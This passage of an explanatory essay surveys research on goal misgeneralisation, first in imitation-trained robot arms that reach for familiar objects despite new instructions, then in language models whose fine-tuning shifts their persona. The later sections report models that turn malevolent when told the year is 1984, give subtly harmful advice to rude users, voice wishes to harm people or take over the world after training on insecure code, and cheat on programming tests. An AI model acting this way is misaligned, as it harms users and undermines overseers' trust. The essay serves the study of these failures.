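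*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that consistent failure may reflect limited ability rather than the absence of a goal. To help distinguish the two if the agent fails, the researchers could put a sphere behind the same wall, with a route already demonstrated, and see whether the agent can make the detour to reach it.

Success wouldn't be conclusive either. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026), which proposes devaluation experiments for AI agents, notes that a network can solve a simple task in many ways, so behaviour alone reveals little about which one it uses. Researchers would also need to alter the agent's internal record of the route and check whether its path changed to match, as others did with the Sokoban agent. So far, the evidence from inside the sphere agent is only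 correlational. Its builders found a neuron that is active whenever the agent is inside a sphere, whether or not the sphere earned a point.

Recent work has also tested whether an agent's choices are consistent with one another. For *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, and retrained many of them to find a different one. They then offered each agent pairs of objects and gave every object a score s, so that

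$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

Scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. These scores could reflect either how much the agent prefers each object or how strongly the object triggers an approach, so they don't rule out habit. The method could be adapted to the sphere game by offering the agent two partners at once and recording which it follows.

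Brown and Young also found that preferences learned in the first stage of training persisted after the second. If the tendency to follow a guide persists in the same way, a short period of retraining with bad guides might weaken it without removing it.

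## Robot arms that reach for the familiar object

Many robot arms learn directly from recordings of people doing a task, unlike the agent in the sphere game. This makes them the closest real counterpart to the imagined robot on the obstacle course. If someone asks one of these arms for a different object in a familiar scene, it will often skilfully pick up the object that people picked up there in the training data.

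### From an instruction to a movement

Engineers call the networks that control these arms vision-language-action models. The model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as a request to put the tomato sauce in the basket, and outputs the arm's next few movements. Developers usually start with a network that has already learned to connect pictures with text. They train it on a large set of robot demonstrations, typically recorded while a person steers an arm by remote control, and then fine-tune it on a smaller set from the scenes and tasks they care about.

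π0.5, a widely tested model from the company Physical Intelligence, produces movements by a method called flow matching. It starts with random numbers z and gradually turns them into arm commands by following

$$\frac{dz}{d\tau}=v_\theta(z,\tau\mid o,l)$$

from τ = 0 to τ = 1. Here o is what the robot observes, l is the instruction and v is the trained network, which determines how to change the numbers at each stage. Training adjusts the network until the finished commands resemble the demonstrators'. The formula differs from the logarithmic score in behavioural cloning, but it also measures only resemblance to the demonstrations.

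Researchers often fine-tune and test these models on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks, where the best models succeed in more than 95% of runs. The test scenes closely match the training scenes, and many scenes have only one task. A model could therefore score well by recognising the scene and repeating what people did there, regardless of the instruction.

### A new request in an old scene

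*Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the models do this by changing only the object named in the instruction and keeping the scene and the arm's starting position the same. The new object was in view and within reach, and the arm had to move it to the same place. The researchers tested π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 in simulation and on real arms. In simulation they also tested two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which learn to predict future camera images as well as movements.

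| Setting | Model | Went for new object | Completed new task | Went for old object | Completed old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| Real arm | π0.5 | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
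| Real arm | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

All four models mostly reached for the old object and usually finished the old task with it. Every object the arms could pick up also appeared in the training data, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the simulated results.

The models did respond to language in other tests. When the researchers replaced the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence, π0.5's success at the original tasks in these simulated scenes fell from 98.2% to 64.9%. In another group of LIBERO tasks, where the scene is always the same and only the instruction identifies the task, the same change reduced success from 98.0% to 11.7%. The model seems to rely on the instruction mainly where training made it necessary.

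Jiang and colleagues also trained probes to identify the requested object from the internal activations of π0.5 and GR00T. The probes were almost always right, so the activations still contained information about the new request. This is not very surprising, because the probes used activations at the positions of the instruction's words, where one would expect some trace of the object's name. The effect of fine-tuning is more informative. Before fine-tuning, π0.5's activations for the instruction clustered by requested object, but afterwards those in the middle layers clustered mainly by scene.

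The researchers estimated how much each kind of input contributed to the movements. In π0.5, the instruction contributed about 26% to 28% in LIBERO and 10% on the real arm. Camera images or the robot's state contributed more. The researchers acknowledge that none of these measurements establishes why the arms chose the wrong object. Editing the activations, as with the Sokoban agent, would be a stronger test.

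### Removing the familiar object

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, first ran a simpler test, giving the models no instruction. OpenVLA-OFT, another vision-language-action model, still completed 69.1% of LIBERO tasks, compared with 97.1% with instructions. π0.5 completed 51.7%, but its predecessor π0 only 18.5%, so the models differ a lot in how far the scene alone can guide them.

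The researchers then built LIBERO-CF, a benchmark of 50 new but feasible tasks in LIBERO's scenes. π0.5 touched the requested object in 30.8% of runs. It completed the requested task in 13.2% of runs and the scene's original task in 60.9%. The gap between these two completion rates was wider for OpenVLA-OFT, at 0.4% and 78.6%.

For 15 of these tasks, the researchers repeated the test with the familiar object removed. Across the three models, average success rose from 20% to 40%, and the share of runs in which the arm touched the requested object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%. π0.5's success rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Removing an object doesn't train the model, so the arms could already do some of the tasks they had failed. This is good evidence that they meet the capability condition in Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation, at least on those tasks. The remaining failures, 60%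 on average, may reflect a real lack of skill.

Fang and colleagues proposed a partial remedy that compares the movement a model produces with the instruction to the one it produces without it, and exaggerates the difference:

$$a = a_{\text{without}}+\omega\,(a_{\text{with}}-a_{\text{without}})$$

Suppose the familiar object is on the left and the requested object is on the right. The arm would move 10 cm left without an instruction and 4 cm left with one. With ω set to 1, the arm still moves 4 cm left. At 1.5, the value the researchers used for π0.5, it moves 1 cm left, and at 3 it moves 8 cm right. Very high values make the arm inaccurate, and the method can't give the model a skill it lacks.

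On LIBERO-CF, this raised π0.5's success rate from 13.2% to 16.8%. The rate reached 21.7% when the researchers trained a separate model, without instructions, to produce the comparison movement. The arm still completed the old task in 36.2% of runs, more often than the new one. On real arms, the version with a separate model raised the average success rate by 17.2 percentage points.

A few demonstrations of the alternative tasks also helped. In four tasks with a real robot arm, the researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of each scene's usual task and up to two of each alternative. With no demonstrations of the alternatives, it succeeded in 3 of 40 trials. With one demonstration of each, it succeeded in 8, and with two, in 22. Two demonstrations combined with the exaggerated instruction raised this to 30. A little variety in training had also helped in CoinRun.

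An earlier study, *From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), seems to suggest the opposite. Across 50 simulated tasks, robot arms usually moved toward the right object but often failed to complete the task. A fine-tuned version of π0 brought its gripper close to the right object in 84.5% of runs, grasped it in 54.4% and completed the task in 30.4%. The researchers call the first figure a measure of intention, although it records only where the gripper went.

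The difference may depend on what else was on the table. Many of the 50 tasks had only the object to pick up and the place to put it, so there was no familiar alternative for the arm to reach for. When tasks combined a misleading object with a request that took some common sense to interpret, the same model got close to the right object in only 38.9% of runs. Getting close to the right object in an uncluttered scene is therefore weak evidence that the arm was carrying out the request.

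### Changing the instruction mid-task

A person might also change their mind after the arm has started moving. *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with two identical bowls, one on a stove and one on a cabinet. The training data included tasks with each bowl, so the scene alone didn't determine which one to fetch. When the researchers switched the instruction at the start, π0 and π0.5 followed the new one in all 80 trials. When they switched it 15 control steps later, the models followed it in only 2 of 80, although the arms were still 20 to 40 steps from grasping anything. In a larger set of late switches, π0.5 finished the old task in 71.9% of trials and froze in 26.9%.

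The researchers proved that ordinary demonstrations can't prevent this. In each recording, the person follows one instruction from start to finish. Once the arm is clearly heading for the stove, the images and the arm's position reveal the task, so the instruction adds no information. Let χ be such a situation and g(χ) the instruction it reveals. For any policy π, one can define a second policy that uses the revealed instruction whatever the user has typed:

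$$\tilde{\pi}(a\mid\chi,l)=\pi(a\mid\chi,g(\chi))$$

In the demonstrations, l and g(χ) always match at these points, so both policies make the same predictions and get the same scores. The policies behave differently only if someone changes the instruction. As with the watering machine, more recordings of the same kind wouldn't distinguish between them, and the simpler policy may be the one that ignores the instruction. When the first image reveals the task, as it does in many LIBERO scenes, this reasoning applies to nearly the whole run.

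The experiments support this explanation. In another part of LIBERO, when the instruction switched to a different object 20 steps into the run, π0.5 followed the switch in only 12 of 48 trials. When only the destination changed, the arm followed the new instruction in all 48 trials with switches up to step 40. Its early movements showed which object it was fetching but not where it would put it. The arm stopped responding to new destinations only at step 80, when it was already carrying the bowl towards the old destination.

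Li and colleagues also built training data that contained switches. A modified π0.5 trained on these data followed 92.1% of late switches.

### Causal confusion

Researchers had noticed imitators responding to the wrong cue well before these models existed. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. Both see the road, but only the first sees the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The first network can fit the recordings well by braking whenever the light is on. This rule fails when the network is driving, because the light won't come on until the network brakes. The second network has to respond to what is on the road, such as a pedestrian, and drives well.

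The first network confuses something that accompanies braking with a cause of braking. The mathematics of causation distinguishes between observing that the light is on and switching it on by hand, which the notation writes as "do". Suppose a driver brakes 10% of the time overall, and the light nearly always accompanies it. Then one might have

$$p(\text{brake}\mid\text{light on})=0.95,\qquad p(\text{brake}\mid do(\text{light on}))=0.10$$

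Behavioural cloning learns the first probability. Once the network is driving, its own actions control the light, so the second probability matters instead. De Haan and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, a policy can get probabilities of this second kind right only if it has identified the true causes of the demonstrator's actions.

They also pointed to an earlier driving experiment in a realistic video game. A network that received the car's recent path as an extra input predicted human driving on unseen recordings better than a network without that input. But when the two networks drove, the one with the extra input averaged 6.49 collisions and the other averaged 3.38, so choosing the network that was more accurate on recordings would have meant choosing the worse driver.

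The robot arms fit this account in two ways. The instruction caused the demonstrator's actions, but because of how people collected the data, the scene at the start of a run also predicts them. Later in the run, the arm's progress towards an object becomes a cue, which, like the brake light, is a result of earlier actions.

De Haan and colleagues' remedy was to train one policy that works with any subset of its inputs hidden, then find the best subset by testing some of them or asking the demonstrator. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ subsets, which is too many to test when the inputs are camera images. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, adapted the method to two simulated arms passing a red cube between them. In every demonstration, six irrelevant cubes sat in fixed positions on the table. When these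 were removed, an ordinary imitator's success rate fell from 89% to 23%, but the adapted method still succeeded 82% of the time. It went beyond pure imitation, because it needed reward from trial runs to choose which image features to use.

Varying the number, position and colour of the extra cubes during training worked slightly better, at 91%, but only when scenes with few cubes were common enough. In this experiment the wrong cue mainly made the arms clumsy. Without the extra cubes, the ordinary imitator still touched the red cube in 87% of runs but lifted it in only 54%.

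In other scenes, the arm can still perform the skill but applies it to the wrong object. Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters, When?*, trained a policy to put an object in a container, then added three objects of the same colour. The policy picked the right object in 39.2% of runs. After a correct pick, it lifted the object 93.8% of the time and placed it 95.5% of the time. On a real arm, the policy succeeded in 17 of 20 trials of one task and 16 of 20 trials of another. When the researchers added look-alike objects and containers, it failed all 20 trials of each task.

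Pasting artificial look-alikes into the training images raised the success rate in simulation from 39.5% to 100% on one task and from 14% to 64% on the other. Another version also received a small picture of the object it should pick up. A separate test with cups showed that this picture directly influenced the robot's choice, since swapping it for a picture of the wrong cup raised the rate of wrong choices from at most 1% to between 35% and 91%.

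*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes the problem as a persistent risk, whether researchers call it causal confusion or drift away from the training data. Each form has needed its own fix, and no one has shown that a fix for one form works for another. The general remedy, DAgger, takes a lot of resources.

### Testing whether intent carries over

*The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) tests whether an imitator can learn what its demonstrator was trying to do. A simulated robot with a gripper moves coloured blocks around a flat workspace. In one task, it has to push every block that matches a coloured region into that region. People demonstrate each task in a single fixed arrangement, and the researchers then change one feature at a time, such as the blocks' colours or positions. They chose demonstrations that would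 show a person the aim clearly enough to handle these changes.

A score of 1 matches a perfect demonstrator and 0 matches doing nothing. Behavioural cloning averaged 0.64 in the original arrangement, 0.56 after small shifts in position and 0.14 when the researchers placed everything at random. Another method trains the imitator against a second network, which is trained to distinguish the imitator's behaviour from the demonstrator's. This method scored somewhat higher, at 0.72, 0.69 and 0.22. Rotating, shifting and recolouring the training images made behavioural cloning much more robust to small shifts, but barely helped with new layouts.

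The low scores show that the demonstrator's intent didn't carry over, but not what the imitator learned instead. A robot might get a low score because it pursues the wrong result or because it can't push a block from an unfamiliar angle. Jiang and colleagues' experiment is more informative because they recorded which object the arm reached for as well as whether it succeeded.

Vision-language-action models are much larger than the networks in MAGICAL and start with broad knowledge of objects and words. Their results suggest that this knowledge doesn't guarantee intent will carry over to new situations. A person who had watched the tomato sauce go into the basket could easily fetch the barbecue sauce when asked.

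### An old goal or a habit

In their real-arm tests, Fang, Feng and colleagues moved the objects around between trials, and π0.5 still often went for the familiar one. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the arm replays a fixed sequence of movements. The arm is better described as heading for a certain kind of object when it is in view than as still wanting the old object.

A habit could also produce this behavior, if the scene triggers a routine and the cameras guide the arm to its target. When the familiar object was removed, the arm often did what the user had asked, so it didn't generally keep looking for that object. But an agent that wanted the object might also switch to another task once the object was gone.

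Li and colleagues also tested a remedy for late switches. After changing the instruction, they moved the arm to a position it would normally pass through on the way to the new bowl, then let the same model continue. It completed the new task in 93.1% of trials and never completed the old one. If the model had adopted the old bowl as a lasting goal, it might have turned the arm back. In this case, the arm's position seems to have mattered more than any such goal.

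But the new instruction was also in effect, which makes the result harder to interpret. A cleaner test would move the arm towards the second bowl without changing the original instruction. The researchers' theory predicts that a policy guided by the arm's position would pick up the second bowl, even though nobody had asked for it. A policy pursuing the first bowl would go back for it.

### When something blocks the way

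Blocking the arm's route, like the long wall suggested for the sphere agent, is another way to tell habits from goals. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced SafeLIBERO for a related purpose, placing everyday objects near the target or directly in the arm's path. *SafeDojo* (2026) tested OpenVLA-OFT with obstacles in the arm's path after training it on demonstrations with obstacles only near the target. Depending on the task, it avoided collisions in 38% to 96% of runs. On one task it succeeded in 66% of runs but in only 32% without a collision, so about half of its successes involved hitting something.

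An arm that follows its usual path without taking account of the obstacle would produce this result, which looks a little like breaking through the wall to reach the finish. To show that the arm chose to go through the obstacle, researchers would need evidence that it compared that path with another.

Researchers can prevent many collisions by adding a safety filter, which changes each unsafe command as little as possible before the arm carries it out. Hu and colleagues' filter solves

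$$u_{\text{safe}}=\arg\min_u\lVert u-u_{\text{model}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x)\ge-\alpha(h(x))$$

where u is the command and h(x) measures the gap between the gripper and the obstacle. The function α limits how fast the gap may shrink, and the limit tightens to zero as the gap closes. The filter raised the share of collision-free runs by more than 50% and also improved task success by nearly 10%. Some of the collisions must therefore have been getting in the way of the task.

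The arms' next moves suggest that they have little ability to replan. In tests on SafeLIBERO, *DetAug* (2026) found that methods of this kind avoided most collisions but often ran out of time because the policy couldn't find a workable route. A policy trained on altered versions of the demonstrated paths completed 52.2% of runs without a collision, over 20 percentage points more than the next best method. *VLPSA* (2026) describes failures in which a filter pushed the arm off its path and the arm then tried to pick up an object that the filter prevented it from touching.

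An arm that keeps trying for a forbidden object may be doing what its training associates with the position where the filter left it, even if it looks stubborn. The filter moves the arm into situations that the demonstrations may not cover, so these failures could come from a lack of skill. They don't show whether the arm has a goal.

### Collisions, excess force and damage

Imitation-trained arms also do potentially harmful things even when the task hasn't changed. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 24 models in existing tabletop and kitchen simulations. A run counted as unsafe if, for instance, a contact force exceeded 200 newtons, or the arm moved a neighbouring object by more than 5 mm or tilted a carried object by more than 15 degrees. Fifteen models succeeded in over 90% of tabletop runs, yet 18% to 28% of their runs were unsafe. In the kitchen simulations,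 38% to 56% of each model's successful runs broke at least one limit.

Fan and colleagues also scored how far each run exceeded its limits. For a measured value x, a limit L and a severe level S, usually twice the limit, the score is

$$d=\min\left(1,\frac{\max(0,\,x-L)}{S-L}\right)$$

so a force of 300 newtons scores 0.5 and one of 400 or more scores 1. Any contact between parts of the arm itself also scores 1. About 7% of tabletop runs succeeded at the task while reaching the maximum.

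Much of this looks like clumsiness. Failed runs broke a limit 58% of the time, compared with 22% for successful ones. Excessive forces on the tabletop typically lasted a single control step, and an arm forcing its way through something would probably push for longer. But more capable models aren't reliably safer. Among five kitchen models tested under the same conditions, success ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, while the share of safe runs stayed close to 50%.

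The training method may help to explain this. Fan and colleagues point out that it measures errors in the arm's movements or final position but does not penalise an unsafe path. An error of one centimetre can therefore count the same whether the arm passes through empty air or knocks over a glass. When the researchers trained π0.5 to prefer safe successes over unsafe ones from the same starting position, its share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to an average of 90.8%.

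More demonstrations can also help. In *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), models fine-tuned on demonstrations without obstacles still collided often. Going from 50 to 500 demonstrations per task, with hazards included, reduced OpenVLA-OFT's collision rate from 20.0% to 11.7%.

All these figures come from simulations, and they depend on where the researchers set their limits. In one kitchen task, every successful run by every model broke a limit, which may reflect the task or the limit more than the models. In a small test on a real arm, Fan and colleagues found that 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe.

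Some of the roughness may come from the demonstrators. A person steering a simulated arm has little reason to be gentle if nothing can break. *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) added simulated damage from impacts, heat and liquids, and found that people gave safer demonstrations on several tasks when they could see the damage as it happened. A model that accurately imitates a rough demonstrator will be rough too, even if it has no goal of its own.

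These studies show imitation-trained arms hitting things on familiar routes, using too much force and persisting with the wrong object, but none shows an arm devising a destructive shortcut. The tasks in OopsieVerse could test for this more directly, because each can be finished by a harmful shortcut or in a harmless way. Researchers could leave the shortcut out of the demonstrations, then make it faster than the harmless way in some trials and slower in others. If the arm caused damage only when that saved time, it would be behaving much more like the robot at the plasterboard wall.

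## Language models trained to speak as a character

Engineers can compare a robot arm with the people whose movements they recorded. This is harder with a language model, which learns from text whose writers are often unknown or dead and whose characters may never have existed. If the model starts to behave like a fictional villain, engineers have no real person to compare it with, because the villain never existed.

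*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how a text predictor becomes an assistant. During pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection of books, articles, code and conversations. As on the obstacle course, predicting what someone does next often depends on knowing what they want. In a story that a Claude model completed after pre-training alone, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. She doesn't know that he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference.

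A pre-trained network can continue a rude forum post as easily as a doctor's letter. Developers want it to produce one character, a helpful assistant, so they format the input as a conversation and have the network write the assistant's turns. Post-training then uses examples to imitate and rewards to adjust the network until those turns match the developers' preferences.

### The Terminator in 1984

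In the first *Terminator* film, set in 1984, a machine comes from the future to kill a woman. In the sequel, a machine that looks the same protects her son. For *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained a language model to respond like the sequel's good Terminator. When they told it the year was 1984, it behaved like the killer in the first film. The forum version of Marks and colleagues' essay, *the persona selection model*, describes this experiment.

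At least two rules fit the good Terminator's answers: "be protective" and "respond as the Terminator would". They lead to the same answers in the sequel's story but different ones when the year is 1984, much as the rules on the obstacle course led to different behavior when there was plasterboard. In 1984, the model followed the second rule and became malevolent. Its training as the good Terminator gave it no reason to be malevolent, so the malice must have come from what it had already learned about the films.

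The watering machine failed because its version of the gardener was wrong, but this model failed because its version of the Terminator was accurate and the trainers had shown only the character's better side. Cohen and Hutter's point that no real person has ever wiped out humanity is less reassuring when the modelled agent is fictional, because many fictional machines try to do so.

Betley and colleagues also trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model then answered other questions as if it were the 19th century. For instance, it said the United States had 38 states. The effect therefore isn't limited to evil characters. In both cases, the model behaved like someone who would plausibly have written the training answers.

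A model can also state a goal only because it suits the character. Marks and colleagues began a reply for Claude Opus 4 with a private thought about not revealing its secret goal, and stopped before naming the goal. The model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example from stories about AI takeover. The researchers think it extremely unlikely that anything in post-training encouraged this goal. The model gave the kind of secret goal that an AI in a story would have, so its answer is poor evidence that it would take any action to get paperclips.

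### Helpers who turn on rude people

*Story Imprinting* (2026), from the research group Truthful AI, reports a similar change of character in a controlled experiment. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for everyday advice. In most of the stories, both people stay polite and the advice is good. In the rest, the person asking suddenly insults the helper, who stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. All the characters are human, and during training the model only had to write the stories.

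The researchers then tested the model as an ordinary assistant, in situations that didn't appear in the stories. When 100 of the 6,000 stories were sabotage stories, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user turned rude and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of the rude conversations. In one example, the assistant first gave cautious advice about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, then recommended bypassing it after the user turned rude.

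Unlike the Terminator model's, this model's fine-tuning data included both sides of the character. But they appeared only in conversations between people, and nothing indicated that an assistant should behave the same way.

In another experiment, researchers trained Kimi-K2.6 on stories in which helpers gave good advice about spreadsheets, but their body language suggested that they disliked the work and preferred comforting people. When the trained model had to choose between a spreadsheet task and an emotional-support task, it chose the spreadsheet 16% of the time, compared with 43% after neutral stories and 66% after stories about helpers who seemed to enjoy spreadsheets. The helpers never stated a preference, so the model had learned something closer to an attitude than to a phrase, and it acted on that attitude in a kind of choice that the stories never showed.

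The model also copied some characters more than others. The researchers mixed 4,000 stories about helpful people with 4,000 about dismissive ones. In the stories, when someone told a character not to do something, the helpful people started talking about bees and the dismissive people about crows. A second version swapped the animals. Although nobody had asked the assistant to imitate either group, it picked up the helpful people's quirk in about 50% of test conversations and the dismissive people's in about 10%. Instructing the assistant to be dismissive reversed this pattern, so the model had learned both quirks and attached each to a type of person.

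These stories were artificial and made up nearly all of the fine-tuning data. When the researchers mixed similar stories into text like that used in pre-training, the quirks transferred much more weakly.

### From insecure code to broad malice

Earlier in 2025, Betley and colleagues had found that an assistant's character can change without any story. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security holes. The model then expressed wishes to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational.

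The misbehaviour is broad but not constant. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested three models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned in this way, collecting 50 answers to each of 24 open-ended questions. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0% before the harmful fine-tuning to 12.6%, 10% and 6% in the three models afterwards.

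In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to other subjects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and several other fields, with 6,000 questions in each. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. For example, after training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

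*Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributes the effect to narrow fine-tuning eroding a model's safety training. That does not seem to be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o without safety training on the same wrong answers, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Safety training may still give some protection. When the researchers rewarded another model, o3-mini, for wrong answers, the version without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the one with it.

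Wang and colleagues argue that the fine-tuning strengthens a character the network could already represent. They compared the network's internal activations before and after fine-tuning and found a pattern they called a "toxic persona". This pattern is active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models, which is good evidence that the pattern helps cause the behaviour. Fine-tuning on about 200 examples of good answers was enough to reverse the misalignment caused by fine-tuning on insecure code.

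Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four openly available models. Strengthening a single pattern produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text connected with these patterns and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This doesn't prove that the models learned the patterns from such stories.

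Sturgeon and colleagues looked for a difference between role-playing and a deeper change in a model. They trained probes on a model's activations to distinguish true statements from false ones, and scaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures raised the scores of false beliefs from the figure's time by only 0.05. In a misaligned version of the same model, the scores of false statements about historical evil rose by 0.28. When challenged, the misaligned model also maintained false statements 56% of the time, compared with 14.2% for the role-playing models.

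The two groups of models were tested on different statements, and the probes may partly measure how likely a statement is to appear in text. Even so, the results suggest that fine-tuning can change more than how a model speaks. They do not show which kind of change the Terminator model underwent.

### Evidence about who is speaking

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic explain these results with the persona selection model. Pre-training gives the network a range of possible characters, and each post-training example acts as evidence about which one the assistant is. Bayes' rule applies to these characters as it did to the rules for the obstacle course.

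Suppose a careless programmer is initially nine times as likely as a malicious one, but the malicious one leaves security holes three times as often. Each insecure answer then triples the odds of malice, so three such answers change the odds from nine to one against to three to one in favour. If the user asks for insecure code, a harmless assistant would write it too, so the answer is no longer evidence of malice. This fits the result with educational code. Developers can use this idea to prevent broad misalignment by rewording training requests to ask for the unwanted behaviour.

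These holes raise the odds of malice only if malicious programmers leave them more often than careless ones do. A commenter on *The persona selection model* raised a similar objection. Most people who write insecure code mean well, so the theory could also have explained the result if the model had not turned malicious. A co-author of the essay replied that the training answers contained holes inserted for no apparent reason, unlike ordinary mistakes, and that the opposite result with the bird names would have been hard to explain. The commenter still thought the code looked like ordinary bad code, and wanted surprising predictions made in advance.

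A strict Bayesian learner would also become almost certain that the speaker is malicious after seeing thousands of harmful answers, but the models that Sturgeon and colleagues checked gave misaligned answers in a small minority of cases. Marks and colleagues themselves think the evidence is against the strictest version of the theory, in which fine-tuning only updates the network's guess about who is speaking.

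The sabotage stories raise another difficulty. A story about two people discussing a household project is not direct evidence about the assistant, and no familiar type of person talks about bees when told not to do something. *Story Imprinting* suggests that the network instead matches patterns in its internal state. Under this explanation, when a conversation resembles the stories closely enough, the network continues it as the stories continued, without having to infer anything about who the assistant is.

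A habit trained into one character may spread widely or stay with that character. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 120 models. Each was trained to show one of four habits, such as mentioning goblins, under one of 15 opening instructions. Models that learned to mention goblins when instructed to be a helpful assistant also did so under many other instructions. In general, habits spread further when the training instruction put the network in an internal state close to its default. The correlation between distance from the default and how narrowly the habit was confined was 0.72 for one of the two base models and 0.59 for the other.

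Zhao and colleagues then trained a "playful" character to answer more like the default assistant before teaching it to cheat on programming tests. Without this preparation, cheating was 18.5 percentage points more common under the instruction used in training than under other instructions. The preparation eliminated this difference. Making the playful character resemble other characters instead reduced the difference to between 7 and 12 points, so closeness to the default probably isn't the only factor.

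Some traits also carry over more strongly than others. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), models fine-tuned on an evil character in one subject showed that trait less strongly in new subjects than models fine-tuned to flatter users or make things up showed theirs. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that a trait's frequency in one subject often predicts its frequency in another well. The relationship is close to linear across several model families after a standard transformation of the percentages.

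### What might be behind the character

Even if post-training selects a character, the network may have other sources of goal-directed behaviour. Marks and colleagues compare several possibilities without settling on one. Under the "operating system" view, the network only runs a simulation, and any goals belong to the characters in it. Under the "masked shoggoth" view, named after a monster from horror fiction, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the assistant only to achieve them.

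A language model might have a simple mechanism that chooses among characters in a way that serves a goal none of them has. If developers train a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to play a character who lies about what they know. It could also learn to switch, whenever the subject comes up, to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020. That character would answer honestly, but the system as a whole would still mislead the user.

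The assistant character might also be following a plan that isn't its own. A second human-like character could be playing the assistant, or the network could be continuing a story in which a helpful assistant gradually becomes corrupt without planning to. The Terminator result resembles the second possibility, since the year indicated which film the model was in.

Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format. The model continued the text as if the request were part of a data file, much as a network with only pre-training would. This counts against the more extreme shoggoth view, because we might expect a network with strong goals of its own to show some sign of them when it isn't playing the assistant.

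Another test is evidence against pure simulation. The researchers wrote a message in which a user promises to ask an easy probability question if a coin lands heads and a question about poisoning a city's water if it lands tails, and they cut the message off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, including ones with heads and tails swapped, it favoured the result that led to the task the assistant prefers, while the model before post-training typically gave each side about 50%.

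Claude was writing the user's words here, so the assistant's preferences affected text outside the assistant's lines. The network itself may have acquired those preferences, or the assistant character's traits may have spread to everything the network writes. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

### People and models choosing their own goals

It is hard to say what a perfect copy of an invented character would do. Comparing models with real people avoids this problem. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, the player chooses one of six potions and then guesses its recipe, an ordered list of two or four ingredients. Some recipes share hidden parts. Nobody tells the players which potions to make or pays them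 for learning recipes, and the game ends with a surprise test on all six recipes.

The researchers compared 175 people with 50 runs of each of five models. Four were general-purpose models. The fifth, Centaur, had received extra training on psychology experiments so that it would behave like a human participant. To measure how widely a player explored, the researchers calculated the entropy of the player's choices:

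$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{6}p_i\ln p_i$$

where pᵢ is the share of turns spent on potion i. A player who divides the turns equally scores 1.79, and one who always chooses the same potion scores 0. A player who chooses one potion on 39 of every 40 turns, and a second potion on the other, scores about 0.12.

| Player | Entropy of choices | Repeated the last choice | Correct while learning | Correct in surprise test |
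|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.67 | 54% | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.51 | 53% | 70% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 93% | 87% | 22% |
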